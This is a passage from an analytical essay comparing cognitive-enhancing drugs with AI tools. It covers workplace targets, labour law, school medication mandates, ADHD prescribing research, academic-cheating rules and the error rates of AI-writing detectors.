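The higher target may not reflect a real gain. Suppose supervisors send back 5% of the unaided reports because of errors, but 20% of those written with AI. Someone working unaided then produces 7.6 usable reports a day, compared with eight for someone using AI. The improvement is about 5%, not the 25% in the raw count. A target based on the raw count would penalise people who work unaided, even though they produce nearly as many usable reports and their work needs less correction.

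The Gulf War squadron had the same problem in a more dangerous form. Its pilots could refuse amphetamine, but the schedule did not allow for many refusals. For both pilots and report writers, the right to refuse is worth much less if the employer sets the workload assuming everyone will accept.

### Contracts and labour law

Hollywood screenwriters won one of the clearest protections. In September 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America reached an agreement with the studios that bars companies from requiring writers to use AI software. Writers may choose to use it if the company consents and they follow its policies. The company must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI.

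The same agreement set minimum numbers of writers for many television series and minimum periods of employment. Those clauses matter as much as the one on AI, because without them a studio could let writers refuse the software but hire half as many and expect the scripts just as quickly. However, writers have to bargain for such terms repeatedly, and the 2023 agreement ran only until May 2026. Most office workers have no union strong enough to win these terms.

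The EU gives workers more rights to be informed about AI than to refuse it. From December 2027 the AI Act will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. An assistant that drafts lift reports would not normally count as high-risk, and a simple count of log-ins may not involve AI. The company in the example could therefore raise its target without triggering this duty.

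A 2002 EU directive fills part of the gap. It requires larger employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, whatever technology is involved. Setting a new target that assumes workers use AI could well count as such a decision. During consultation, the representatives can ask how the company measured the gain from AI, but the company can still go ahead if they object.

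German works councils, which employees elect, have a stronger right, because an employer needs their agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024, though, a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to block ChatGPT. Employees used it through a web browser with their own accounts, and the employer couldn't see what they did with it. The decision leaves a council with a much stronger case when the company provides the accounts and logs their use, as Accenture reportedly did with some senior staff.

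US state lawmakers have mostly dealt with employers' use of AI to make decisions about workers. Since January 2026, an Illinois law has required employers to tell staff when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline, and has forbidden uses that discriminate. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Neither measure addresses whether employers can require workers to use AI. Most US employees work "at will", so an employer can generally dismiss them for refusing to use an AI tool unless a contract or a specific law prevents it.

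California's warehouse law offers a better model for regulating the lift company. Since 2022 it has required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and any penalties for missing them, and has barred quotas that prevent them from taking breaks. A similar law for offices could make the company disclose that it set its target of ten assuming workers would use AI. It could also require a target that people can meet in normal hours without AI.

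### Four possible rules

Appel's approach suggests banning employers from requiring an enhancer. This is a good rule for surgeons and modafinil. It protects surgeons' control over their own bodies and still lets them ask a doctor for the drug. The hospital loses little, because it can provide naps and a second surgeon. The hospital would also have to avoid rotas that people can manage only on modafinil.

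The same ban would be too broad for AI. Companies need to be able to choose their software, and some of it now includes AI that staff can't switch off. If the lift company replaced its reporting system, a single employee could insist on keeping the old one. The ban also wouldn't stop the company from raising the target to ten. It makes more sense in work such as screenwriting, where people have a strong interest in the words being their own.

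Rules could also let employers recommend an enhancer but allow staff to refuse it without penalty. The military consent form promised something similar, but the commander could still ground a pilot who refused. A surgeon would need a firmer promise that covered future promotions and shifts as well as formal punishment. The hospital could still send an exhausted surgeon home, provided it did the same to one who had taken modafinil and was still unsafe.

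At the lift company, a right to refuse means nothing unless the people who refuse keep a target of eight reports. Their colleagues may object to producing ten for the same salary. The company could pay a bonus for the extra two, so people who refuse would earn less but keep their jobs. That would restore some competitive pressure, but it still seems a fair compromise as long as the bonus depends on usable reports and basic pay doesn't fall.

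A stricter rule would let employers require an enhancement only if they could prove a benefit. Modafinil would fail this test today, since nobody has shown that regular doses make surgeons' patients safer. Even after a positive trial, the hospital would also have to show that the gain outweighed the harm to the surgeon and that rest couldn't achieve the same result.

The AI assistant could pass, but the company would have to compare usable reports and missed faults among staff with and without the tool, and check whether regular users become worse at spotting faults alone. These checks would be expensive for a small firm and unnecessary for software that only corrects spelling, but it is reasonable to ask for them before a company dismisses people or changes their pay for not using AI. A company that requires the tool should also accept responsibility when a careful employee follows the tool's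 bad advice.

Finally, the law could require an enhancer where it makes other people safer. Suppose staff miss 12 dangerous faults in every 1,000 reports without AI and seven with it. A writer who refuses the tool would then miss about five more faults every six months, putting the people who use the lifts at risk. Personal preference is a weak reason to refuse, much as it would be for a surgeon who disliked washing their hands.

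If modafinil reduced surgical errors by a similar proportion, the case for requiring it would still be weaker, because the surgeon would have to accept a medical risk and the hospital could usually find someone who had slept. A remote hospital with one surgeon and a dying patient has no one else to call on. Even then, the surgeon should decide whether to take the drug, and the hospital should treat the lack of a second surgeon as its own failure.

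An employer can also require AI for safety without raising the target. The lift company could have staff write each report themselves and then use the assistant to look for missed faults, so that they keep practising the skill they need to judge its suggestions. If the check took six minutes per report, checking eight reports would take 48 minutes a day, and the company would have to lower the target to about seven or hire more people.

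## Setting rules for schools and examinations

An employee who refuses an enhancer can look for another job, but most children have to attend school. In the early 2000s, some American parents complained that schools would not teach their children unless the children took medication, and Congress banned the practice. Schools and universities have found it harder to decide when using an enhancer counts as cheating and whom to exempt, and AI has made both decisions more urgent.

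### The US ban on compulsory medication

The House Committee on Education and the Workforce recorded the complaints in *Child Medication Safety Act of 2003* (2003), its report on an early version of the ban. Katherine Bryson, a Utah state legislator, testified that school staff were deciding children had ADHD when the real trouble might be hunger or poor teaching. She said parents who refused medication were threatened with their child's expulsion or charges of medical neglect. The bill at first covered only Schedule II drugs such as Ritalin, but the committee extended it to all controlled drugs, including modafinil.

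The House passed the bill 425 to 1, although nobody had established how often schools made such demands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes on Coerced Medication*. A spokesman for Susan Davis, who cast the only vote against it, said she thought the bill was "a solution looking for a problem".

In a 2004 revision of the main federal law on special education, Congress required states to forbid school staff from making a child get a prescription for a controlled drug in order to attend school, be assessed for special education or receive services (U.S. Department of Education, *Section 1412 (a) (25)*). Teachers may still tell parents what they have seen in class and suggest an assessment. A 2015 law, *20 U.S.C. § 7101*, repeats the ban for schools that receive certain federal grants.

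Some advocacy groups for disabled children disliked the idea. The Consortium for Citizens with Disabilities argued in *The Child Medication Safety Act, S. 1390* that threatening schools with the loss of federal money could create barriers to learning, especially for children with serious emotional disorders. The mental health charity NAMI complained in *House Hearing out of Step with President Bush & Surgeon General* (2003) that the hearings trivialised mental illness in children.

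These objections are stronger against some state laws. In 2001 Connecticut barred school staff from even recommending stimulants, which could discourage a teacher from mentioning a real problem. The federal ban leaves teachers free to speak and takes away only a power that no school needs. It was worth passing even if few schools had abused that power, but it doesn't stop a school from phoning a child's parents every day until they see a doctor.

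### Test pressure and prescriptions for ADHD

Schools have considerable influence over who is diagnosed with ADHD. Bokhari and Schneider (2011), in *School accountability laws and the consumption of psychostimulants*, cite research in which a teacher or other school employee was the first to suggest ADHD in 52.4% of cases. In another study, 17.7% of mothers said pressure from the school, such as insistent calls, had finally made them seek treatment.

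Around 2000, many US states were judging schools on test results, and the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 then required every state to do so. This gave schools a reason to encourage treatment for ADHD, because a child who gets it may score higher and disrupt other pupils less.

Bokhari and Schneider examined three kinds of state law: those that offered help to struggling schools, those that rewarded successful ones and those that penalised failing ones. They compared how ADHD drug use changed between 1999 and 2003 in states that adopted these laws and states that did not. Offering help was associated with a 3.1% rise in use, and rewards with a 2.6% rise. Penalties made no significant difference, perhaps because states rarely imposed them.

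The two economists then used a 2003 survey of 49,527 children in public schools, 9.5% of whom had an ADHD diagnosis. Their model predicts a rate of 7.9% if no state had any of the three laws and 10.5% if every state had all of them, a difference of about 1.1 million children. Around 60% of diagnosed children took medication regardless of their state's laws, so more diagnoses meant more children taking medication.

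The survey covers a single year, so states with strict laws might have had more diagnoses for some other reason. Bokhari and Schneider therefore checked 6,714 children at private schools, which the laws did not cover, and found no link between the laws and diagnoses. This supports their conclusion, but the margin of error in that smaller group only just excludes an effect as large as the one in public schools.

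The results also don't show that the extra diagnoses were wrong. Bokhari and Schneider suspect that schools were noticing children they had previously overlooked. They argue that if doctors had simply given in to schools, the share of diagnosed children on medication would have risen, but it stayed at 60%. Most diagnoses already led to a prescription, though, so a school that wanted calmer pupils didn't need that share to rise, and the steady figure fits either explanation.

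A later study, reported in Psychiatric News (2015), found that ADHD diagnoses among children from low-income families rose by 56% between 2003 and 2007 in states where No Child Left Behind first attached consequences to test results, compared with 19% among similar children in states that already had such consequences. The difference did not continue after 2007. Hinshaw, one of the researchers, said in the Psychiatric News article *Education Policies May Influence ADHD Diagnoses* that the policy may have caused "an overdiagnostic surge". That is possible, but diagnoses would also rise temporarily if schools were working through a backlog of children whose ADHD had been overlooked.

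King, Jennings and Fletcher (2014), in *Medical Adaptation to Academic Pressure*, found that school-aged stimulant users filled 30% more prescriptions during the school year than in summer. They used records of patients aged 20 or under who filled stimulant prescriptions in 2007 and 2008. Sparks (2014), in *Drugs and Accountability*, gives the number of patients as 4 million. In term time, the average family collected a new supply every 41 or 42 days, according to King (2015) in *School pressures are driving stimulant use among middle class children*. Thirty daily doses last 42 days if a child takes them only from Monday to Friday.

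Richer families were more likely to save the drugs for term time, even when they saw the same doctor as poorer ones, so the difference probably came from parents. This gap was significant only in states that held schools strictly to account. King thinks academic pressure had made school hard for these children to manage without medication, not that their families were trying to raise test scores. Prescription records don't show which motive parents had. A child who copes without Ritalin in the summer but not in class may still have ADHD, so a summer break from the drug doesn't prove that the parents wanted enhancement.

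School rules can affect prescribing in less obvious ways. French children born in December are usually the youngest in their class. On average, they were 54% more likely to get a stimulant prescription than children born in January, according to *ADHD diagnosis and methylphenidate consumption in children and adolescents*. Some of them probably got a prescription only because their teachers compared them with older classmates.

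### What happened when Quebec made the drugs cheaper

Extra prescribing would be less worrying if it reliably improved children's education. *Do Stimulant Medications Improve Educational and Behavioral Outcomes for Children with ADHD?* (Currie, Stabile and Jones, 2013) tested this using a 1997 reform in Quebec, which made drug insurance compulsory and set up a public plan for residents without private cover. The insured share of Quebec's population rose from 55% in 1996 to 84% in 1998, while coverage elsewhere in Canada grew slowly. Stimulant use among children rose by about 2.5 percentage points more in Quebec than in other provinces, from a starting level of about 2%.

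A national survey had followed the same children since 1994. In 1996, before the change, parents' answers gave each child an ADHD score from 0 to 10, diagnosed or not. If wider access to the drugs helped, Quebec children with high scores should have improved compared with similar children elsewhere.

For each extra point on the scale, the share of children who moved up a grade as normal fell by 1.28 percentage points, from about 93%. Maths scores and relationships with parents also got worse. In the longer term, girls with more symptoms became more likely to have depression and less likely to continue their education after school.

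The drugs are unlikely to explain all of this. Each extra point on the scale raised stimulant use by only about 0.43 percentage points, a third of the fall in normal progress. Even if every additional child on stimulants had repeated a year because of them, most of the fall would remain unexplained. Either something else in Quebec was hurting these children or the estimates are imprecise. Currie and colleagues ruled out some alternatives. For example, Quebec introduced subsidised childcare in the same year, but maths scores and grade repetition also got worse among children too old to have used it.

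The study measured the effect of ordinary prescribing, which may be far from the best possible treatment. Boys with few symptoms were as likely to start taking the drugs as boys with many. Currie and colleagues also describe a Danish study in which treated children had fewer hospital visits and less contact with the police, though their test scores barely differed. A child who is doing well on Ritalin therefore need not stop because of the Quebec results. But more medication may not mean more learning, so education ministries have reason to watch prescription rates when they attach rewards to test scores.

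### Whether taking a stimulant is cheating

In 2011 Duke University in North Carolina began to treat the unauthorised use of prescription drugs for academic performance as cheating. Such use had previously violated only the university's drug policy. *Conduct policy changes reflect drug abuse*, an article in Duke's student newspaper, The Chronicle, reports that students proposed the change. Their discussions began after a survey of 3,407 students at Duke and another university found that about 9% had taken ADHD drugs without a prescription since starting college. Stephen Bryan, who ran the student conduct office, admitted that the rule would be hard to enforce and said the students wanted to "at least symbolically make a statement".

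By the end of the ban's first semester, nobody had reported a case to Bryan's office, according to The Chronicle's *Adderall abuse continues despite ban*. Bryan saw no improvement in behaviour, and the dean of students called the ban "relatively inconsequential". One student, who had written a 15-page paper overnight on Adderall, was carrying more than a dozen pills to sell. A campus survey found that 2.4% of students had used some type of amphetamine in the past year, which would be 156 users at a university with 6,500 students.

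Part of the problem was that drug use is hard to prove. The Chronicle's *‘They did everything they could to make me feel guilty’* (2017) reports that Duke brought 170 cheating cases of all kinds in 2015–16 and required "clear and convincing evidence" for a finding of academic dishonesty. A teacher can use a copied paragraph as that evidence, but has nothing similar when a student takes a pill in private.

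Students disagreed about whether the rule was right. The Chronicle's editorial *Duke and dope* (2016) compared taking the drugs to looking over a neighbour's shoulder. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a student who copies an answer gets credit for knowledge they lack, while a student on Adderall still has to write the paper. Competition is a better argument for the rule. An earlier Chronicle editorial, *Neurostimulants are symptom not disease*, argued that a ban made sense at such a competitive college. A senior who had never studied on Adderall felt obliged to work harder to keep up with students who had, and pointed out that some classes were graded on a curve.

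Another senior, who had taken the drugs, said that everyone should be able to get them and that illegal use was a victimless crime. Illegal use harms other students if the drugs work and teachers grade on a curve, though the trials suggest that the average advantage is small. In a survey of Ivy League students, 41% called stimulant use for academic performance cheating, according to The Carlat Report's *One-Fifth of Ivy League Students Have Misused Stimulants* (2014). Among those who had misused a stimulant, 18% agreed, compared with 46% of those who never had. Users may have been excusing themselves, or people who saw nothing wrong with the drugs may have been more willing to try them.

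Steve Nowicki, Duke's dean of undergraduate education, was more concerned about students' health than about cheating. But rules against cheating can put health at risk. Duke's 2023–24 code (Duke University, 2023) shields students from drug charges if they seek medical help, but not from charges under other policies. A student with chest pains after taking Adderall for an examination might hesitate to call an ambulance for fear of a cheating charge.

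The University of North Carolina, by contrast, had no separate charge for using Adderall to study in 2011, but the minimum penalty for possessing the drug illegally was a one-semester suspension, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Rude awakening* (2011). A university can therefore punish possession without deciding whether using the drug is cheating. Duke's rule has some value as a statement to students who would rather not take stimulants, but a rule that catches nobody won't reassure them that their rivals have stopped.

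### Who should be exempt

Duke's rule covers only "unauthorized" use, so a student who takes Adderall as prescribed for ADHD isn't cheating. This exemption can cover many students. *Prescription Stimulant Medical and Nonmedical Use Among US Secondary School Students*, which used surveys from 2005 to 2020, reports that about 8% of pupils took prescribed stimulants. At 116 of the 3,284 schools surveyed, at least a quarter did.

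The exemption is fair, because making these students sit a chemistry paper without their medication would partly test their ADHD. But it depends on a diagnosis that some families can get more easily than others. King, Jennings and Fletcher suggest that richer American families may be using medical treatment to pass on educational advantages, perhaps without meaning to. The pattern seems to be reversed in France, where more than a third of diagnosed children lived in families on a low-income health scheme that covered only 7.8% of the population. Some of the medication also reaches other students. Sharif and colleagues cite a finding that the main source of methylphenidate was fellow students with ADHD who didn't take theirs regularly.

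Disabled students also need exemptions from rules against AI. Many already use software that reads text aloud, turns speech into writing or captions a lecture, and much of this software now relies on AI. US disability regulations offer the useful principle that an examination should measure what it is meant to measure, and not a candidate's impaired sight, hearing, speech or hand movements, unless it is meant to test those abilities.

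Schools could apply the same principle to AI tools more widely. A dyslexic student in a history examination could use software that reads the questions aloud and corrects spelling, because the student would still have to supply the historical argument. The same software would defeat the purpose of a spelling test. A chatbot that wrote the argument would defeat the purpose of the history examination, whatever the student's diagnosis. A more difficult case is an AI tool that breaks a research project into steps for a student with ADHD, because it helps with a disability but also does some of the planning that the project may be meant to assess.

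Schools can avoid arguments about who qualifies for an AI tool such as a spelling corrector by giving it to every pupil, which they should not do with a controlled drug such as Ritalin. If correct spelling earns no marks in history, there is little reason to reserve the software for pupils with a diagnosis, and families then have less reason to seek one. Schools still need to decide case by case which pupils may use a tool that would help anyone with the skill being tested.

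### AI bans and AI requirements

Duke added AI to its rules on academic dishonesty in 2023, as The Chronicle's *Duke Community Standard updated to address AI, re-define disciplinary action* (2023) reported. That year's code lists AI among the "unauthorized shared resources" that count as cheating, in the same list as unauthorised prescription medication. The important difference is who authorises their use, which is a doctor for a prescription drug such as Adderall and a teacher for AI.

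Permission therefore varies between courses. Duke's Fuqua School of Business expects students to follow each instructor's rules on authorised use and disclosure. John Jay College's *Definitions and Examples of Academic Dishonesty* tells students to follow the policy for each assignment. This lets a college forbid AI in a first programming course and encourage it in a later one. But a student may face different rules in each course and could break one by mistake.

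The two largest US school districts chose simpler rules in September 2026. New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York had also blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023, but it reversed that decision within months.

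A ban makes most sense for young children, who are still learning to read, write and calculate, and who can't easily judge when help has replaced practice. The case is weaker for a 17-year-old, especially since some AI tutors have improved results in examinations taken without AI. A school ban also can't control AI use at home. A pupil whose parents pay for a good AI tutor and supervise its use may benefit, while a classmate copies answers from a free chatbot without a teacher's advice. Los Angeles could use its moratorium to let a random half of its interested schools try a tutor that withholds answers, then compare the two groups' results at the end of the year.

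Some universities now require students to learn about AI. Ohio State University announced in June 2025 that it would build AI into every undergraduate's education, starting with the class of 2029. In December 2025, Purdue University's trustees approved an AI competency requirement for undergraduates who enter in autumn 2026 or later.

The arguments for the 2004 ban on schools requiring medication apply only weakly to requirements that students use AI tools. Congress wanted to leave medical decisions to parents and doctors, and learning to use a chatbot isn't a medical decision. Universities already require students to use statistical software. But a university that requires an AI tool should pay for it and limit what the supplier can do with students' data. A student who objects to having an account could analyse answers the instructor has generated with the tool, and would learn much the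 same about when to trust them.

### What an AI detector can prove

Universities that forbid AI need a way to detect it, and many have tried software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI, and the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 45 of the AI essays and 19 of the 950 that students wrote themselves. If the university accused all 64 students, about 30% of them would be innocent.

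With a 2% error rate, the chance that an accused student is guilty depends on how many students cheat, which the university doesn't know. Many people would wrongly assume the chance is 98%.

| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 30% |
| 300 | 270 | 14 | 5% |

A detector is therefore least reliable as evidence in a class where almost everyone is honest. When 30% of accused students are innocent, a flag alone is hardly the clear and convincing evidence that Duke required.

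The risk also grows with each assignment. If errors are random, an honest student who submits 40 essays during a degree has a 55% chance of at least one false accusation. In practice, detectors may wrongly flag the same students repeatedly. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors may do better, but a university should test them on its own students' writing before relying on them.

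A flag can still be a good reason to talk to the student. Suppose a teacher asks all 64 flagged students about their sources and arguments, then clears 15 of the 19 innocent ones and, mistakenly, 4 of the 45 guilty ones. Of the 45 students still accused, 4 (9%) are innocent. Checking drafts and notes could reduce that share further. But a nervous student may struggle to explain their own essay, and a student who used AI may have studied the essay carefully enough to explain it well.

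Rules on AI use carry a greater risk of the "culture of suspicion" that Mihailov and Savulescu feared from drug bans, because an AI detector can produce 19 false accusations in an afternoon. Duke's stimulant rule is unlikely to have led to many, since it produced no reports in its first semester.

### Choosing what to protect

A history department setting a rule for its essays first has to decide what it most wants to protect, because no single rule protects everything.

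| Rule | What it mainly protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI | Practice in working unaided | Honest students compete with those who ignore the ban |
| Disclosure | The teacher's knowledge of how students worked | Students who admit using AI may get lower marks than those who hide it |
| Supervised examination | The grade as evidence of unaided ability | It can't easily test long research or careful revision |
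| Teaching with AI | The ability to use the tool and check its answers | Unaided skill may decline if nothing else tests it |

As with mathematics papers, disclosure of AI use works best when it doesn't reduce the author's credit. A teacher who learns that half the class used AI to find a thesis can spend the next lesson teaching students how to find one themselves.

Many institutions have gone back to supervised assessment. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets for handwritten examinations, had risen by 80% over two years at the student store of the University of California, Berkeley. The accountancy body ACCA decided to end most remote examinations from March 2026 because of cheating. The University of Sydney separates "secure" assessments, which staff supervise, from "open" ones, in which students may use AI.

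Sydney's approach seems the most promising for older students, because it lets them practise with AI and still checks what they can do alone. Much depends on how the two kinds of assessment are weighted. Suppose AI raises a student's coursework mark by 15 points and can't affect a supervised examination. Using AI then adds 9 points to the total if coursework counts for 60% of the grade, but only 3 if it counts for 20%. With the lower weighting, the department has much less reason to investigate who used AI.

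The department could also keep long essays and ask each student about theirs in person. Ten-minute interviews with 100 students would take nearly 17 hours. That is a lot of staff time, but probably a better use of it than arguing over detector scores. Disabled students would need alternatives, as they do for written examinations.

Giving more weight to examinations could increase illegal stimulant use. Elizabeth Prince of Duke's Student Wellness Center suspected that such use at Duke followed the national pattern and peaked around midterm and final examinations. A department that moves most of its marks from coursework to one three-hour paper may reduce the temptation to use AI but give students a stronger reason to take Adderall the night before. Several shorter supervised tests spread over the term would guard against AI use about as well and make each night of revision matter less.
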